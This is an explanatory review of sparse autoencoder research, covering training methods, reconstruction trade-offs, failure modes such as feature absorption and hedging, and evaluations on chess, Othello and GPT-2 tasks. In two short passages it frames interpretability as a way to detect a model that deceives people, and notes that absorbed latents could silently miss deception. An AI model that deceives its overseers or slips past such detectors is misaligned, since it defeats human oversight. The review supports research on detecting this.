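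Anthropic's team had hoped for a bounce that would identify the right number of features. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a similar bump or knee in their trade-off curves, where one level of sparsity was clearly best, but the curves were smooth. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts, though they thought confirming it would take many more experiments. Researchers therefore couldn't use the curve to choose an SAE, but they could use it to rank training methods, and in 2024 several teams did.

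### Four changes to the encoder

The new methods mostly addressed a weakness of the ReLU encoder that is easy to see in the pentagon from earlier. When only feature 1 is on, an encoder needs to ignore the false readings of 0.31 for features 2 and 5 without changing the true reading of 1.00:

| Encoder | Latent outputs | Active latents | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 1.00, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 | 3 | 0.04 |
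| ReLU, bias of −0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Threshold of 0.35 | 1.00, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

A ReLU encoder can remove the false readings only by lowering all of them, including the true one. The L1 penalty lowers them further because it penalizes the size of each output as well as whether it is on, which causes the shrinkage described earlier. A threshold removes small readings and leaves large ones unchanged.

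**Gated SAEs.** Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder into a gate that decides which latents are on and a second part that sets their strength:

$$f = \mathbb{1}\big[W_g(x-b_d)+b_g > 0\big]\odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_m(x-b_d)+b_m\big)$$

The first factor is 1 or 0 for each latent, and ⊙ multiplies the two factors entry by entry. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer pushes the strengths down. Each latent uses the same direction in both parts, with a different scale and bias, which makes the encoder equivalent to a ReLU with a threshold.

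A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 provides no gradient for training, so the team penalized the positive values inside the gate before the jump. They also added a loss term that is lower when those values alone allow a good reconstruction. These extra steps take up to 50% more computation, so the team gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents to make the comparison fair.

Gated SAEs were a Pareto improvement at every site the team tested in three language models with up to 7 billion parameters. At many sites they needed half as many active latents to recover the same share of the loss. When the team corrected for shrinkage by adjusting only the strengths of the latents in a trained ReLU SAE, it gained surprisingly little of this improvement. The rest apparently came from learning directions that were better for reconstruction.

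**TopK SAEs.** Gao and colleagues used the TopK encoder mentioned earlier, which dates from 2013. Because it keeps *k* latents on each input, researchers can choose the L0 directly, without trying many values of *λ*. TopK SAEs had a curve comparable to that of Gated SAEs and better than that of ReLU SAEs, and their lead over ReLU SAEs grew with width.

The disadvantage is that every token gets the same number of latents. In the pentagon example, *k* = 1 gives the right answer, but *k* = 2 would also keep one of the false readings of 0.31. The SAEs also overfit to the chosen *k*. When Gao and colleagues allowed somewhat more latents after training, reconstruction improved a little, but it became much worse when they allowed many more.

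*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent its own learned threshold. Outputs below the threshold become zero, and the rest pass through unchanged. The penalty is *λ* times the number of active latents, so it doesn't depend on how strongly they fire. If only one latent is active, with output *z*, dropping it adds *z*² to the squared error and reduces the penalty by *λ*. With *λ* = 0.1, keeping the latent lowers the total loss only if *z* is above about 0.32.

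Changing a threshold slightly usually has no effect on a given input, because no output is close enough to cross it. Over many inputs, though, some outputs do cross, and the average loss changes smoothly. The team estimated this change from outputs within a narrow window around the threshold and used the estimate as the gradient.

On Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, JumpReLU SAEs gave more accurate reconstructions than Gated SAEs at any L0, and matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs. The team called this a mild improvement. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of latents, but the team suspected that removing them might push the JumpReLU curve back towards the Gated one, which would mean that part of JumpReLU's gain came from these latents.

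*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxed the requirement that every token use the same number of latents. During training, the SAE keeps the *n* × *k* largest outputs across a batch of *n* activations. With 100 activations and *k* = 32, it keeps 3,200 outputs, which can be distributed in any way among the activations. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces this selection, so the result for one token doesn't depend on the others in its batch.

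The number of active latents did vary, from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. These SAEs reconstructed activations better than TopK SAEs on both models tested, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Compared with JumpReLU SAEs, they had lower reconstruction error and lower language model loss on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma, they had lower reconstruction error at every sparsity level but lower language model loss only at *k* = 16, which shows that the two reconstruction scores can rank methods differently.

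Bussmann and colleagues thought BatchTopK's main advantage over JumpReLU was that it lets users set the average L0 directly. The JumpReLU team had already described a version of their penalty that aims for a chosen L0, which makes this advantage smaller. BatchTopK has remained in use, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) relies on it for every SAE.

### Scaling up

With a number to minimise, researchers could also plan much larger SAEs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They had no gold standard for judging an SAE, so they used the training loss, which combines reconstruction error with the L1 penalty. Lower loss tended to go with interpretable latents. They called the loss "a useful proxy" but had little confidence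 that it was the best one.

The lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law as training compute increased. This relationship was used to choose how long to train the largest SAE. All three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token, but 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead.

Gao and colleagues had the same problem with dead latents, which reached 90% in some of their tests. They reduced it by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss. Only 7% of the latents were dead in their 16-million-latent SAE. For GPT-4, they found that the unexplained share of the variance depended on the number of latents *n* and the number active *k* roughly as follows:

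$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}$$

The second term does not depend on *n*, so widening the SAE does not reduce it. At *k* = 32 it is 0.20, and at 16 million latents the first term adds another 0.10. If the formula holds beyond the sizes Gao and colleagues tested, an SAE with 32 active latents will always fail to reconstruct at least a fifth of the variance in GPT-4's activations. They hadn't expected such a limit, and suggested that the activations may contain noise or some kind of structure other than sparse directions.

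They also pointed out that the trade-off curve stops being meaningful for extremely wide SAEs. An SAE with a separate latent for every possible activation would reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent, but it would just be a list of activations and would explain nothing. Even at ordinary widths, having more latents makes it easier to achieve a lower error, so comparing SAEs of different widths by their error isn't quite fair.

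Gao and colleagues therefore added other tests. Besides measuring language model loss in terms of training compute, they used three:

- **Known concepts.** They collected 61 labelled datasets for concepts such as sentiment and language. For each one, they trained a classifier on every latent separately and recorded the best result.
- **Precise explanations.** Automated scores tend to reward explanations that are too broad. Bills and colleagues had found a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "stop" still scored well. Gao and colleagues used simple token patterns as explanations and checked both how many of the latent's activations a pattern caught and how often the pattern was wrong.
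- **Narrow effects.** They switched off one latent at a time and measured how widely the model's predictions changed. In GPT-2 Small, the effect was equivalent to changing 10–14% of the possible outputs, compared with 60% when they switched off one entry of the residual stream.

Wider SAEs generally did better on all of these tests. Raising L0 helped with the known concepts and made the effects narrower, but it also made the latents harder to explain with token patterns. These trends did not hold with 512 latents active in a 768-dimensional space. No value of L0 was best for everything, so the choice of a point on the curve depends on what the SAE is for. Gao and colleagues called their known-concept score quite noisy, and it also depends on the researchers correctly guessing which concepts the model represents.

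### What the reconstruction misses

An SAE's reconstruction error can be partly predicted from the original activation, so it isn't just random noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, showed this on SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear function to predict the error from the activation and tested it on held-out activations. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. Another linear function predicted 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

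We would expect some of this if the SAE lacks latents for certain features. For example, if it has no latent for French, its error on French text will include the French direction, which a linear function can read from the activation. A wider SAE could fix this by learning the missing latent.

The nonlinear part of the error, which the linear function couldn't predict, seems harder to reduce. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the SAEs got wider at a fixed L0. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part reconstructed it less accurately than the other SAE reconstructed the linear part, and its latents were less interpretable, which suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer features left to learn. Even so, the nonlinear part, like the linear part, raised the language model's loss in proportion to its size.

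The errors are also unevenly distributed across text. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a small SAE's error on a token, multiplied by a constant, predicted a large SAE's error well. An SAE that explains 90% of the variance on average may therefore do much worse in some contexts, even after we make it wider.

Engels and colleagues also describe a dispute about how much the SAE's errors harm a model's predictions. Wes Gurnee found that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions hurt predictions more than random changes of the same size. Two later studies found that this difference disappeared when the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another. I think the later comparison is fairer, since a change in a random direction may have little effect on anything the model uses. It makes the SAE's errors look less unusual, but they still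 harm predictions as much as Gurnee found.

### What a better curve is worth

Researchers can compute reconstruction scores and L0 cheaply from unlabelled text, without raters. By contrast, Bricken and colleagues estimated that using a large language model to simulate 100,000 latents on one 4,096-token passage would cost $12,500–25,000 at 2023 prices. A research team comparing dozens of SAEs couldn't afford to run that kind of test on each one.

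Reconstruction and sparsity scores can also distinguish between methods that human raters can't tell apart. In the Gated study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had raters judge 342 latents as interpretable (2), maybe interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0). Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average than ordinary ones, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, so the team could say only that they were at least comparable. In the JumpReLU study, raters found Gated, TopK and JumpReLU latents about equally interpretable. Automated scores showed small differences between the three, but even an SAE with random weights scored clearly above zero.

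The best argument for reconstruction scores is that some uses of SAEs require completeness. Cunningham and colleagues describe the goal of listing all of a model's features to guarantee that it won't do something dangerous, such as deceive people. An SAE that misses a third of the variance can't support such a guarantee, however clear its latents are, because a dangerous feature might be in the missing third.

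But the 2024 results don't show that a better curve means truer or more useful latents. Halving the number of active latents is a large gain on the curve, yet raters could barely detect a difference in the latents. Bussmann and colleagues didn't measure interpretability, and expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK ones because the designs are similar. In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues said it was unclear how well even their interpretability ratings tracked the qualities that make an SAE useful, and called for tests on practical tasks. A better curve also doesn't guarantee that the directions are closer to the true ones, because a dictionary of wrong directions can sometimes give sparser and more accurate reconstructions than the right one.

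## Why can a sparse, accurate reconstruction use the wrong features?

An SAE's loss doesn't depend on whether its latents match features, so training moves towards a wrong dictionary if it has a lower loss than the right one. Researchers have found several situations where this happens, mostly in toy data whose features they chose, and have then looked for signs of each in language models.

### Shrinkage

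The mildest case is the shrinkage we met earlier, in which a latent has the right direction but reports too low a strength. Suppose a feature has strength 2, a latent points exactly along it, and the L1 penalty has *λ* = 1. If the latent outputs *x*, the loss is

$$(x-2)^2 + |x|$$

If a feature has strength 2 and *λ* is 1, an output of 2 reconstructs it perfectly, but the sparsity penalty makes the loss 2. An output of 1.5 gives the minimum loss, 1.75, which is a squared error of 0.25 plus a penalty of 1.5. In general, the best output is the true strength minus *λ*/2, or zero if the feature is weaker than *λ*/2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that this bias need not make the code sparser, since a latent counts as active whether it outputs 1.5 or 2.

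*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) measures shrinkage in SAEs trained on models that play chess and Othello. It also lists early fixes, such as training the SAE a little longer without the penalty.

### Composed features

An L1 penalty can also change which directions an SAE learns. For example, a network might store two colours and two shapes in a plane, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1, 0), triangle at (0, 1) and circle at (0, −1). Every input has one colour and one shape. An SAE with four latents could learn the four features or the four combinations, such as "red triangle" at (0.71, 0.71).

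A red triangle with both strengths equal to 1 has the activation (1, 1). An SAE with the true features needs two latents, whose outputs add up to 2. An SAE with the combinations needs one latent with an output of 1.41. Both SAEs reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second has a lower L0 and a lower L1 penalty.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They trained a toy model like that of Elhage and colleagues on such data, then trained SAEs on its two-dimensional activations. When the two features in each input always had equal strengths, only one of five SAEs found any true features.

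To the team's surprise, the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly when the two strengths were independent. This can happen because the combinations need less total output on average. If red has strength *a* and triangle has strength *b*, the true features need a total output of *a* + *b*, and the combinations need 1.41 times the larger of *a* and *b*. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, these totals average 1.00 and 0.94.

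The team then trained SAEs on data in which 75% of inputs contained a single feature. More SAEs found the true features, but many still learned combinations. The penalty explains this less well, because the true features now need an average output of only 0.63, against 0.77 for the combinations. Some of these SAEs may have got stuck in a worse solution.

Anders and colleagues acknowledge that this toy problem is unusually favourable to combinations. Two colours and two shapes make four combinations from four features, while five colours and three shapes make 15 combinations from eight features. They expected SAEs to find the true features when each combination is rare. One could also argue that the combinations are the natural units of the data if colours never appear without shapes.

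Signs of composition appear in language models too. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) cites work that trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first. The second SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". This doesn't prove that the original latent was wrong, since a language model may have a feature for Einstein as well as one for each of these properties.

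### Absorption

Some features imply others. The word "short" starts with S, so whenever a feature for "short" is on, a feature for "starts with S" should be on too. Call the general feature the parent and the specific one the child. Suppose the parent fires on 20% of inputs and the child fires on a quarter of those. An SAE with two latents can represent them in two ways:

| Input | Share of inputs | Latents on in the true code | Latents on in the absorbed code |
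|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 80% | none | none |
| Parent only | 15% | parent | parent |
| Parent and child | 5% | parent, child | child |
| **L0** | | **0.25** | **0.20** |

Both codes reconstruct every input perfectly. In the absorbed code, the child latent's decoder direction is the sum of the two features, so the parent latent can stay off when the child latent fires. This makes the code sparser, but the parent latent misses 25% of the cases it should detect. The absorbed code also has a lower L1 penalty, about 0.22*λ* compared with 0.25*λ* for the other code, when decoder columns have length 1.

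An encoder can easily produce this behaviour. If the parent latent's encoder row is the parent direction minus the child direction, its dot product is 1 when only the parent is on and 0 when both are on. Chanin and colleagues proved that training can get there gradually. Subtract a fraction *δ* of the child direction from the parent latent's encoder, and add the same fraction of the parent direction to the child latent's decoder. Reconstruction stays perfect for any *δ* from 0 to 1, and in our example the latents' average total output is

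$$0.15 + 0.05\,(2-\delta)$$

This falls steadily as *δ* rises, so the penalty pushes the SAE all the way to full absorption.

The team confirmed this with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) could fire only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was active, while the two unrelated features were unaffected. Absorption was only partial when the child sometimes fired without the parent. When this was true of 5% of the child's firings, the parent's latent still fired if both features were active, but at 0.67 instead of 1. A BatchTopK SAE also showed absorption, although it has no L1 penalty, because using fewer latents for one input leaves more for the other inputs in the batch.

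For a test on language models, Chanin and colleagues chose a word's first letter as the parent feature because they could look up its correct value. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. They trained a linear probe for each letter, then, in each Gemma Scope SAE, found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe. In every SAE, the latents were less accurate than the probes.

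One latent in a layer 3 SAE looked like a good detector of words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of cases it finds, was 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short". A latent that responds to variants of "short" fired instead. This second latent's cosine similarity with the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

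The team then switched off each latent in turn while the model named the first letter of "short". Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the S direction from that latent, switching it off had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the S information in the "short" latent.

The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and others trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts a case only if none of the letter's main latents activate and a single other latent has a dominant effect. But spelling may be an extreme example, since a word always determines its first letter. Looser hierarchies might cause only partial absorption.

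Absorption is worse than the more familiar splitting of a feature into several latents because it is harder to notice. One SAE had separate latents for lowercase and uppercase L, and a user who noticed both could combine them. With absorption, a latent misses a few arbitrary words but looks correct in most examples, so a user has little reason to look for the exceptions. If the latent is supposed to detect something like deception, the user could miss some cases without knowing it.

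### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to prevent absorption by changing the loss. They put the latents in a fixed order and required the first *m* of them to reconstruct the activation on their own, for several values of *m*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. Their main SAEs had 65,536 latents, with smaller dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 nested inside. The smallest has room only for widely useful concepts, and its reconstruction can't use more specific latents from outside it to fill gaps.

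Our two-latent example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose there is also an inner dictionary that contains only the parent latent. When both features are on, the true code gives the inner dictionary a squared error of 1, because the child is missing. The absorbed code gives it a squared error of 2, because the parent latent is off too. Both features are on in 5% of inputs, so absorption adds 0.05 to the inner dictionary's average error. In a version with an L1 penalty at both levels, absorption lowers the average penalty by only about 0.08*λ*, which is less than 0.01 when *λ* is 0.1.

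On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the absorption rate on the first-letter task was 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. The Matryoshka SAEs needed one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAEs needed three. The Matryoshka SAEs were slightly less accurate, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. At higher L0, splicing in either kind of SAE raised the language model's loss by a similar amount.

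Matryoshka SAEs are slightly worse than BatchTopK SAEs on the trade-off curve, even though their latents are much more reliable on this task. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nesting doesn't guarantee that separate training runs will find the same features.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrower dictionary has less absorption but causes a different problem. An SAE with only one latent for the same parent and child would ideally use it to represent the parent and ignore the child. If the latent's encoder and decoder share a direction of length 1, pointing that direction at the parent gives an average squared error of 0.05, all from the missing child. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards the child reduces the error to 0.035. The latent still fires on the same inputs, so L0 doesn't change.

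Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named this failure and trained one-latent SAEs on two perpendicular features to see when it occurs:

- When the features fired independently, the latent learned the more common feature correctly, though the decoder bias picked up some of the other one.
- When one feature implied the other, the latent learned a mixture, and a stronger L1 penalty didn't help.
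- When the features were positively correlated without a strict hierarchy, a weak penalty allowed mixing and a stronger one prevented it.
- When the features tended not to fire together, the latent included a *negative* amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty again didn't help.

With two latents, the SAEs learned both correlated features correctly, as long as neither feature implied the other. Hedging therefore comes from having too few latents, and the reconstruction error causes it. The pressure for sparsity causes absorption, which requires enough latents for both features.

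To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the team trained an SAE, added 64 new latents, and continued training. If an old latent had been covering part of a feature that a new latent represents, it should lose that part. The team measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with an unexpanded SAE trained on the same tokens. They then subtracted the movement along 64 random directions.

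The resulting score was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, but it stayed above zero even at 65,536. In one example, a new latent learned to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most had been responding to "rel", an HTML attribute used in those links. This looks like hedging, but the overall score is less conclusive because decoder directions may drift more along directions common in real activations than along random ones, which would raise the score even without hedging.

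Matryoshka SAEs are especially vulnerable to hedging because their inner dictionaries are narrow. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder and absorption subtracts it, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two errors. In a toy problem with one parent and three children, multiplying the inner dictionary's loss by 0.25 gave a nearly perfect SAE. But they showed that a single multiplier can't always balance every group of features.

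### Choosing the wrong L0

An SAE with enough latents can still learn mixtures of features if too few latents can fire at once. Suppose two perpendicular features are each on alone in 10% of inputs and on together in another 10%. The SAE has a latent for each feature, but only one latent can fire at a time. If each latent points in its feature's true direction, the SAE reconstructs either feature perfectly when it is on alone but misses one of them when both are on, for an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting each latent 22.5 degrees towards the other feature makes the reconstruction of single features less accurate but reduces the average error to 0.059.

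Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect in larger toy problems. They first used five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with an average of two on at a time. One feature was correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature, but did not mix with one another.

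Next they used 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE whose directions exactly matched the true features had an error of 4.88. The correct SAE had the higher error whenever L0 was below 11. A researcher who compared the two on a trade-off curve would have rejected the correct one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error. Some small changes to it reduce the error, so the problem lies in the objective rather than in unlucky training. When L0 was too high, some latents also mixed features, but many remained correct. Training recovered the features when L0 started too high and was lowered to 11, but not when it started too low and was raised.

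Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so the team looked for signs of it in the decoder. If latents mix in the same correlated features, their decoder directions should become more alike. In the toy data, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers using a few SAE latents also worked best at around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the team concluded that most are too sparse.

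The estimate of 200 is less certain than the toy result. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity curve was nearly flat over a long range, and its lowest point wasn't at the bend the team used. The best L0 also depends on the test. In the first-letter experiments on Gemma 2 2B, single latents were most accurate at an L0 of about 25–50 in earlier layers and 50–100 in later ones, and the best value varied by letter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspected that one L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

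### What the 2022 data left out

These failures help explain why the Conjecture team's SAEs recovered nearly all the features in their synthetic data. Most of the conditions that cause the failures were missing:

| Failure | What causes it | Conjecture's synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | L1 penalty | Present, but MMCS compares only directions |
| Composed features | A few combinations that occur often | About 5 of 512 features on at once, with no fixed combinations |
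| Absorption | One feature implies another | No hierarchy |
| Hedging | Too few latents, with related features | As many latents as features in the basic test |
| Wrong L0 | Too many or too few active latents, with correlated features | Penalty range chosen by comparison with the true features |

Independence matters most for composed features and the two kinds of mixing. The Conjecture team tried to correlate its features, but they may have been independent anyway. If all 512 had been equally common and independent, any given pair would have fired together on only about one input in 10,000, so an SAE would have gained little from giving that pair its own latent.

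The lack of hierarchy may also explain why overly wide dictionaries did little harm in the Conjecture team's tests. In a language model, where many concepts imply others, extra width increases absorption, but narrowing the dictionary increases hedging, so there may be no width that avoids both.

### When does training recover the true features?

Proofs can show whether these problems come from poor training or from the objective itself, but only under simplified conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* assumes that features are independent and equally sparse, and that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. Its SAE has at least as many latents as features, shares weights between the encoder and decoder, and has no biases or L1 penalty.

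Under these conditions, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error, but the latents' outputs can still be wrong. Suppose features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions and have strengths 1.0 and 0.8. They mostly cancel, so the SAE outputs 0.2 for feature 2 and zero for feature 3. Unlike the shrinkage from an L1 penalty, this loss happens before the activation reaches the SAE. If features are so rare that almost no input contains two at once, they almost never cancel, and the outputs are almost always correct. If the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, this solution is also unique, apart from the order of the latents.

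The condition on dot products is restrictive because a space with *n* dimensions can hold at most 2*n* directions with no positive dot products between them. The condition excludes even the pentagon, where neighbouring features have a dot product of 0.31, and the much heavier superposition that researchers expect in language models.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow the encoder and decoder to differ and place no such limit on the directions. They assume that activations are sums of rare, non-negative features, again without biases, and approximate the loss by considering one feature at a time. The approximate loss is zero if and only if the SAE reconstructs each feature correctly when that feature appears alone. If there are more latents than features, many dictionaries can do this, including some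 that contain none of the true directions. A sparsity penalty might rule some of these out, but, as we have seen, it can favour the wrong dictionary.

Training can also stop at a solution that isn't the best one. For example, an autoencoder might have two latents, one of them dead, for two perpendicular features. The live latent responds equally to both features, and its decoder returns half of each whichever one is present, which leaves a squared error of 0.5. Changing only the live latent's encoder or only its decoder can't reduce the error, and the dead latent receives no gradient, so it stays dead. Tang and colleagues call such a point a partial minimum and prove that one exists for every way of dividing the features into groups that share a latent, provided an encoder can produce that grouping.

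Training won't necessarily get stuck at all of them, because it adjusts the encoder and decoder together. But restarting dead latents did reduce the final loss of an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, as the theory predicts. The theory's account of absorption is weaker. It shows that an encoder can produce the absorbed pattern, but its analysis is limited to features that appear alone, while a child feature always appears with its parent. The proof in *A is for Absorption* covers the case where parent and child appear together.

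Tang and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. TopK SAEs recovered 84.9% of the features with a cosine similarity above 0.95, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none. The Conjecture team's ReLU SAEs had recovered nearly all their features, so the ReLU failure here may be due more to the training settings than to a limit of ReLU SAEs. Steering some of the TopK SAE's latents towards known true directions raised recovery of the remaining features to 87.6%, but this requires knowing some of the true features in advance.

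## What tests were built to go beyond reconstruction?

Synthetic data comes with a full list of true features, but no network ever used them, and nobody has such a list for the features a language model uses. In 2024, researchers began testing SAEs on trained networks for which they knew some of the features.

### Board games

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* uses two small language models, one trained only on records of chess games and the other only on Othello. The chess model predicts what follows moves such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". The records never show the board, yet 99.8% of the model's moves are legal, which would be hard to achieve without tracking the pieces.

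The researchers listed yes-or-no properties of the board that a model should represent, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, which gives 768 properties, and Othello has 128. For chess they added strategic properties, such as whether the player to move is in check. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and gave each one two scores.

Coverage measures whether each property has its own latent. A latent counts as on when its output exceeds some fraction of its maximum. For each property, the researchers found the latent with the highest F1 score as a detector of that property, then averaged these scores over all properties.

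Board reconstruction measures how much of the board one can recover from all the latents together. For each latent, the researchers used 1,000 games to list the properties that held at least 95% of the time when it fired. On another 1,000 games, they predicted every property listed for any latent that fired, and computed the F1 score of the predicted board.

The two scores differ when several latents each detect only some cases of the same property. Suppose four latents each fire on a different quarter of the boards with a knight on f3, and on no other boards. Each has perfect precision but finds only a quarter of the cases, so its F1 score is 0.4, and so is the coverage of this property. Together they find every knight on f3, so the reconstruction is perfect.

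The best results for pieces on squares were:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An appendix gives lower figures for the chess SAEs, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. By either set of figures, the SAEs recovered much of the board, but they usually had no single latent for a given piece on a given square. Many latents responded to a configuration, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3, like the composed features described earlier. Linear probes could read nearly all of the board information from the activations, so the SAEs missed some of what was there.

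Results for strategic properties were mixed. One latent detected check perfectly, but the best latent for pins scored 0.33, compared with 0.67 for a probe. Some high scores also had little to do with the board. An SAE trained on a model with random weights scored 0.93 on whether the player still had a queen, probably because queens tend to disappear as the game goes on and even random activations contain the move number. The researchers ignored pieces on their starting squares for the same reason. The chess model's first layer contains very little information about the board, but counting those pieces would have raised the reconstruction score of an SAE on that layer from 0.01 to 0.52.

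The new scores partly agreed with the old ones. They were highest near the bend of the trade-off curve, where a few active latents already give a good reconstruction. But SAEs with 8,192 latents did better on the board scores than those with 4,096, even though the two sizes looked equally good on that curve. The researchers also tried a new training method, *p*-annealing, which starts with the L1 penalty and gradually changes it towards a count of the active latents. SAEs trained this way matched Gated SAEs on coverage, although the Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss in some comparisons.

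These scores depend on properties that people chose, and a network may represent the board using different ones. This is less of a problem for piece positions, which largely determine the legal moves, than for pins and forks. It is a bigger problem in ordinary text, where researchers know less about what the model needs to represent.

### A dictionary built by hand

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used a task in which GPT-2 Small should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced this behavior to specific attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some heads detect which name appears twice and where, and others then copy the remaining name.

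Three attributes therefore describe each sentence: the name that answers it, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. Makelov and colleagues gave each value of each attribute its own vector. The vector for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. An activation *a* is then roughly the overall average $\bar{a}$ plus three of these vectors:

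$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{answer = Mary}} + u_{\text{repeated = John}} + u_{\text{answer comes first}}$$

To change the answer to Mike, one subtracts the Mary vector and adds the Mike vector. The right result for such an edit is known, because one can run the model on a sentence about Mike and insert its real activation. Edits with the supervised dictionary led to the same next word as the real activation more than 80% of the time. The dictionary thus gave the team a realistic standard for SAEs on the same task, which they compared in three ways:

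1. **Approximation.** They replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right name to the repeated one. They also removed the reconstruction, leaving only the average and the SAE's error, to check that the preference disappeared.
2. **Control.** They changed an attribute by removing a few latents and adding a few others, and compared the model's next word with the one the real activation produced.
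3. **Interpretability.** They looked for latents that matched attributes, such as "the answer is Mary", and tested whether those latents had the expected effect on the model.

The control test allows latents that don't match the three attributes, since other latents could work just as well. It also measures how much of the activation an edit removes, because an SAE could otherwise pass by having one latent for each full combination of names and order. Swapping that latent would change the answer, but it would also replace everything else.

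In the first version of the study, many latents had clear meanings but gave poor control. Edits using SAEs trained only on sentences of this type had to change more latents than edits using the supervised dictionary, and were still less accurate. Edits using SAEs trained on general web text often had to change 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect, and did about as badly as edits using SAEs trained on the task with fixed, random decoder directions.

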